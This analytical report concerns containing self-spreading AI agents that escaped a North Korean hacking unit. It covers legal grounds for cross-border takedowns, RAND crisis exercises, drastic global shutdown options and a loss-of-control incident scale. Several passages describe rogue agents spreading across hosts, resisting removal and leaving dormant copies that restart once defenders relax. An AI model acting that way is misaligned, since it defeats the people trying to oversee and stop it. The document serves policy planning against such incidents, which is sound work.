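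Without the host state's consent, the legality of an operation depends on whose rights it affects. Under the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, police may look at data in another member state without that state's permission only if the data are public or somebody entitled to disclose them agrees. The convention gives them no general permission to delete programs there. Britain recognises no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, so it might say that removing malware from a foreign server breaks no international rule. France would probably disagree, at least if the operation had effects on French territory.

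Countermeasures are the usual remedy against a state that has broken the law. They are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disrupting another government's servers, but are lawful as a response to that government's own breach. Under the International Law Commission's Articles, they must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state must normally call on the other state to comply first, although it may take urgent countermeasures to protect its rights.

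Countermeasures have a serious weakness in this case. They are lawful only against the responsible state. North Korea's breach might justify the United States in disrupting the unit's servers in Pyongyang, but it would not justify entering a server in Finland, which has done nothing wrong. The purpose must also be to make the responsible state comply. If North Korea can't recall the agents, pressure cannot make it do so, though it could still persuade it to hand over the signing key or the original instructions. Breaking into the unit's network to steal the key is harder to classify as a countermeasure, since the aim would be to stop the agents directly rather than to change Pyongyang's behaviour.

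A state may plead necessity, even if no one is at fault, when breaching another state's rights is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

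Germany and the Netherlands accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations, but only under strict conditions. Stopping agents that are about to shut down a hospital's systems might meet those conditions, while stopping agents that steal from cryptocurrency wallets almost certainly would not. The plea also fails if Finland would have acted when asked. A Japanese law of May 2025 gives the country's police and armed forces domestic authority to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad, normally with approval from an independent commission.

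### If the country with the copies refuses

A country that learns of copies on its territory should investigate, order the host to preserve evidence and have the machines switched off. If due diligence is binding in cyberspace, the country has a duty to take these steps as far as it reasonably can. A poor country with a handful of cyber specialists would have to do less than Germany, and could meet much of its duty by accepting help.

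A country asked to cooperate with foreign investigators might have understandable reasons to refuse. Its officials may suspect the investigators of wanting to spy, want the evidence for themselves, or doubt the accusation, especially if part of it is secret. But if the country refuses and makes no attempt to deal with the copies of the agents, it could breach its duty of due diligence, which would expose it to countermeasures too. The United States and Britain would find this awkward to argue, because neither is convinced that the duty is binding.

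Private network operators could act sooner by cutting off the company hosting the agents. In November 2008, two companies that connected a Californian host called McColo to the internet cut it off after a journalist sent them evidence that criminals were using it. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight, although it recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere. Cutting off a host can also take down its innocent customers. This would be realistic for a small company in an uncooperative country, but hardly for one of China's large cloud providers. If Beijing refused to help, other governments could only protect their own networks and keep negotiating.

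### A rehearsal in Washington

Containment would also depend on what governments believed they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that simulated a meeting of the president's senior security advisers. Participants first heard that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but they did not know who was behind it. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

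Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was the cause, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Mobilising against China and cooperating closely with it in the same week would be very hard.

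Participants in all four runs also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have entered. They doubted the US government could carry out a large, targeted shutdown, because it would need to know which systems were running, and the companies that make and operate them would have to cooperate.

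About fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and most of the others analysts. The group was small and RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise cannot show what a president would do. But the problem it identified would be even more confusing in the North Korean case, because two of the answers would be true at once. A state would have made the agents, and nobody would control them. Retaliation might deter the next release, but it would not stop these agents and could end any chance of getting the key.

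Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* weighed sharing threat intelligence with only a few trusted allies against sharing it widely, even with potential adversaries. They also wanted governments to agree in advance when to escalate. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

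Many of their recommendations are for AI developers, who should prepare fast and flexible ways to contain their systems. This makes sense when the developer runs the model, but helps much less when a hacking unit runs it and hides the agents.

### Shutting down much more than the agents

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and worldwide if ordinary methods failed. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to humanity or the US government, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

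The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers. The pulse could also wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer doubts that it would ever be workable.

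An internet shutdown would be less destructive but difficult to complete. One approach is to disable the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate them, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored records had expired, but an agent that had saved the numerical addresses it needed could still connect. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the agents in place.

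The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control. A state that used them against another state's escaped agents would be releasing self-spreading agents into the same networks, and it would need to be much better at recalling them than the first state was.

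None of this would be proportionate to a few hundred agents that steal cryptocurrency. The scale of responses in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) helps show the mismatch. Class 0 covers targeted measures up to a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 means widespread emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as power, with catastrophic side effects.

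He also distinguishes accidental loss of control, where the problem lies in how systems interact, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI works against the people trying to stop it. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, and deliberate steps of increasing severity against an adversarial AI, each kept in place until somebody has verified that the danger is over.

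North Korea's agents would not fit neatly into either group, because the unit would have lost control by accident but some copies might resist removal. Gruetzemacher describes a similar case, a swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud services and household devices, and classes it as adversarial. North Korea's agents also fit poorly on his scale. Three hundred copies at sixty hosting companies are too scattered for a measure aimed at one data centre, but they wouldn't justify shutting down a cloud region. Containing them would take sixty small actions in perhaps twenty countries, which is mainly a problem of coordination.

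His most useful point for this case is that containing an AI does not neutralise it, so the danger returns if defenders relax their measures while copies remain. A capable AI might leave dormant copies that restart when the news suggests the emergency has passed. Agents built for theft may never plan that far ahead, but a disconnected server still holding a copy would have the same effect when its owner plugged it back in.

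### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still called it a plan in a speech on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. There was still no public sign that the incident channel had opened.

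The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident for their AI incident channel. Before the Shenzhen meeting, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also asked who would staff each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice. Both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.

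Reports from large AI companies would probably miss agents that a North Korean unit had built from an open-weight model. The threshold for a warning might also be too high. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would likely focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A warning about escaped agents would be most valuable weeks before such harm, when there were few copies and they had done little damage.

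Still, the channel could help with the confusion that RAND's exercise revealed. If the agents attacked American companies from servers in China, Beijing could quickly tell Washington that it had not sent them. Washington would have reason to doubt this, because a guilty government would say the same. Beijing would be more convincing if it also supplied server records, a copy of the agents' instructions and the addresses of the wallets they paid into. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper, notes that China's emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

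North Korea is not part of the channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists it only among the subjects the two leaders discussed. No other channel for AI incidents is publicly known to include it. North Korea does not belong to Interpol, and it stopped answering South Korea's regular hotline calls in April 2023. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, open to all members, but it is unclear whether Pyongyang has named anyone. An urgent message could go through North Korea's mission to the UN in New York or the UN Command's telephone line at Panmunjom, on the border with South Korea, but neither was set up for passing on a signing key.

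Beijing would be the most promising intermediary, especially if the agents had robbed Chinese banks. The two governments could agree now on what China would ask North Korea for and how it would pass the answer on. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues more generally for preparing such tools in advance, because improvising everything during an AI crisis would probably take too long.

### Who would act first, and who would pay

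A hosting company with a suspicious customer, an exchange that had lost money or a security researcher would most likely be the first to notice the agents, and probably the first to act. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins curbed the WannaCry worm by registering a domain found in its code, before any government had stopped it. A host could switch off the first copies within hours. National agencies might send out warnings within days, but warrants and requests to other countries would take weeks or months. A host that acted alone might destroy the evidence needed to find the other copies, so it should save the agent's files and records before wiping the machine.

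Everyone would pay for their own part of the response, at least at first. Hosts and internet providers would pay staff to search for copies, owners would replace damaged machines, and taxpayers would fund the police. North Korea might owe all of them compensation, but they would be unwise to wait for it.

Some of the work needed to contain the agents would have little incentive behind it. Tracing stolen money can pay for itself, since victims will share what they recover. Bybit offered a tenth of any recovered funds to the people who traced or froze them. A cloud provider gains by removing an agent that uses a stolen account. But nobody earns anything by persuading the owner of a cheap television box in another country to throw it away.

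No organisation is therefore responsible for removing the last copies from neglected machines. Somebody would have to keep counting the copies for years, warn the machines' owners again and decide when it was safe to stop. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that took part in the work on Conficker, comes closest to doing this today. It sends national agencies free daily reports about infected machines on their networks, but it can't make anyone clean them. In 2020 its largest sponsor withdrew, and it had to appeal for donations to keep its servers running.
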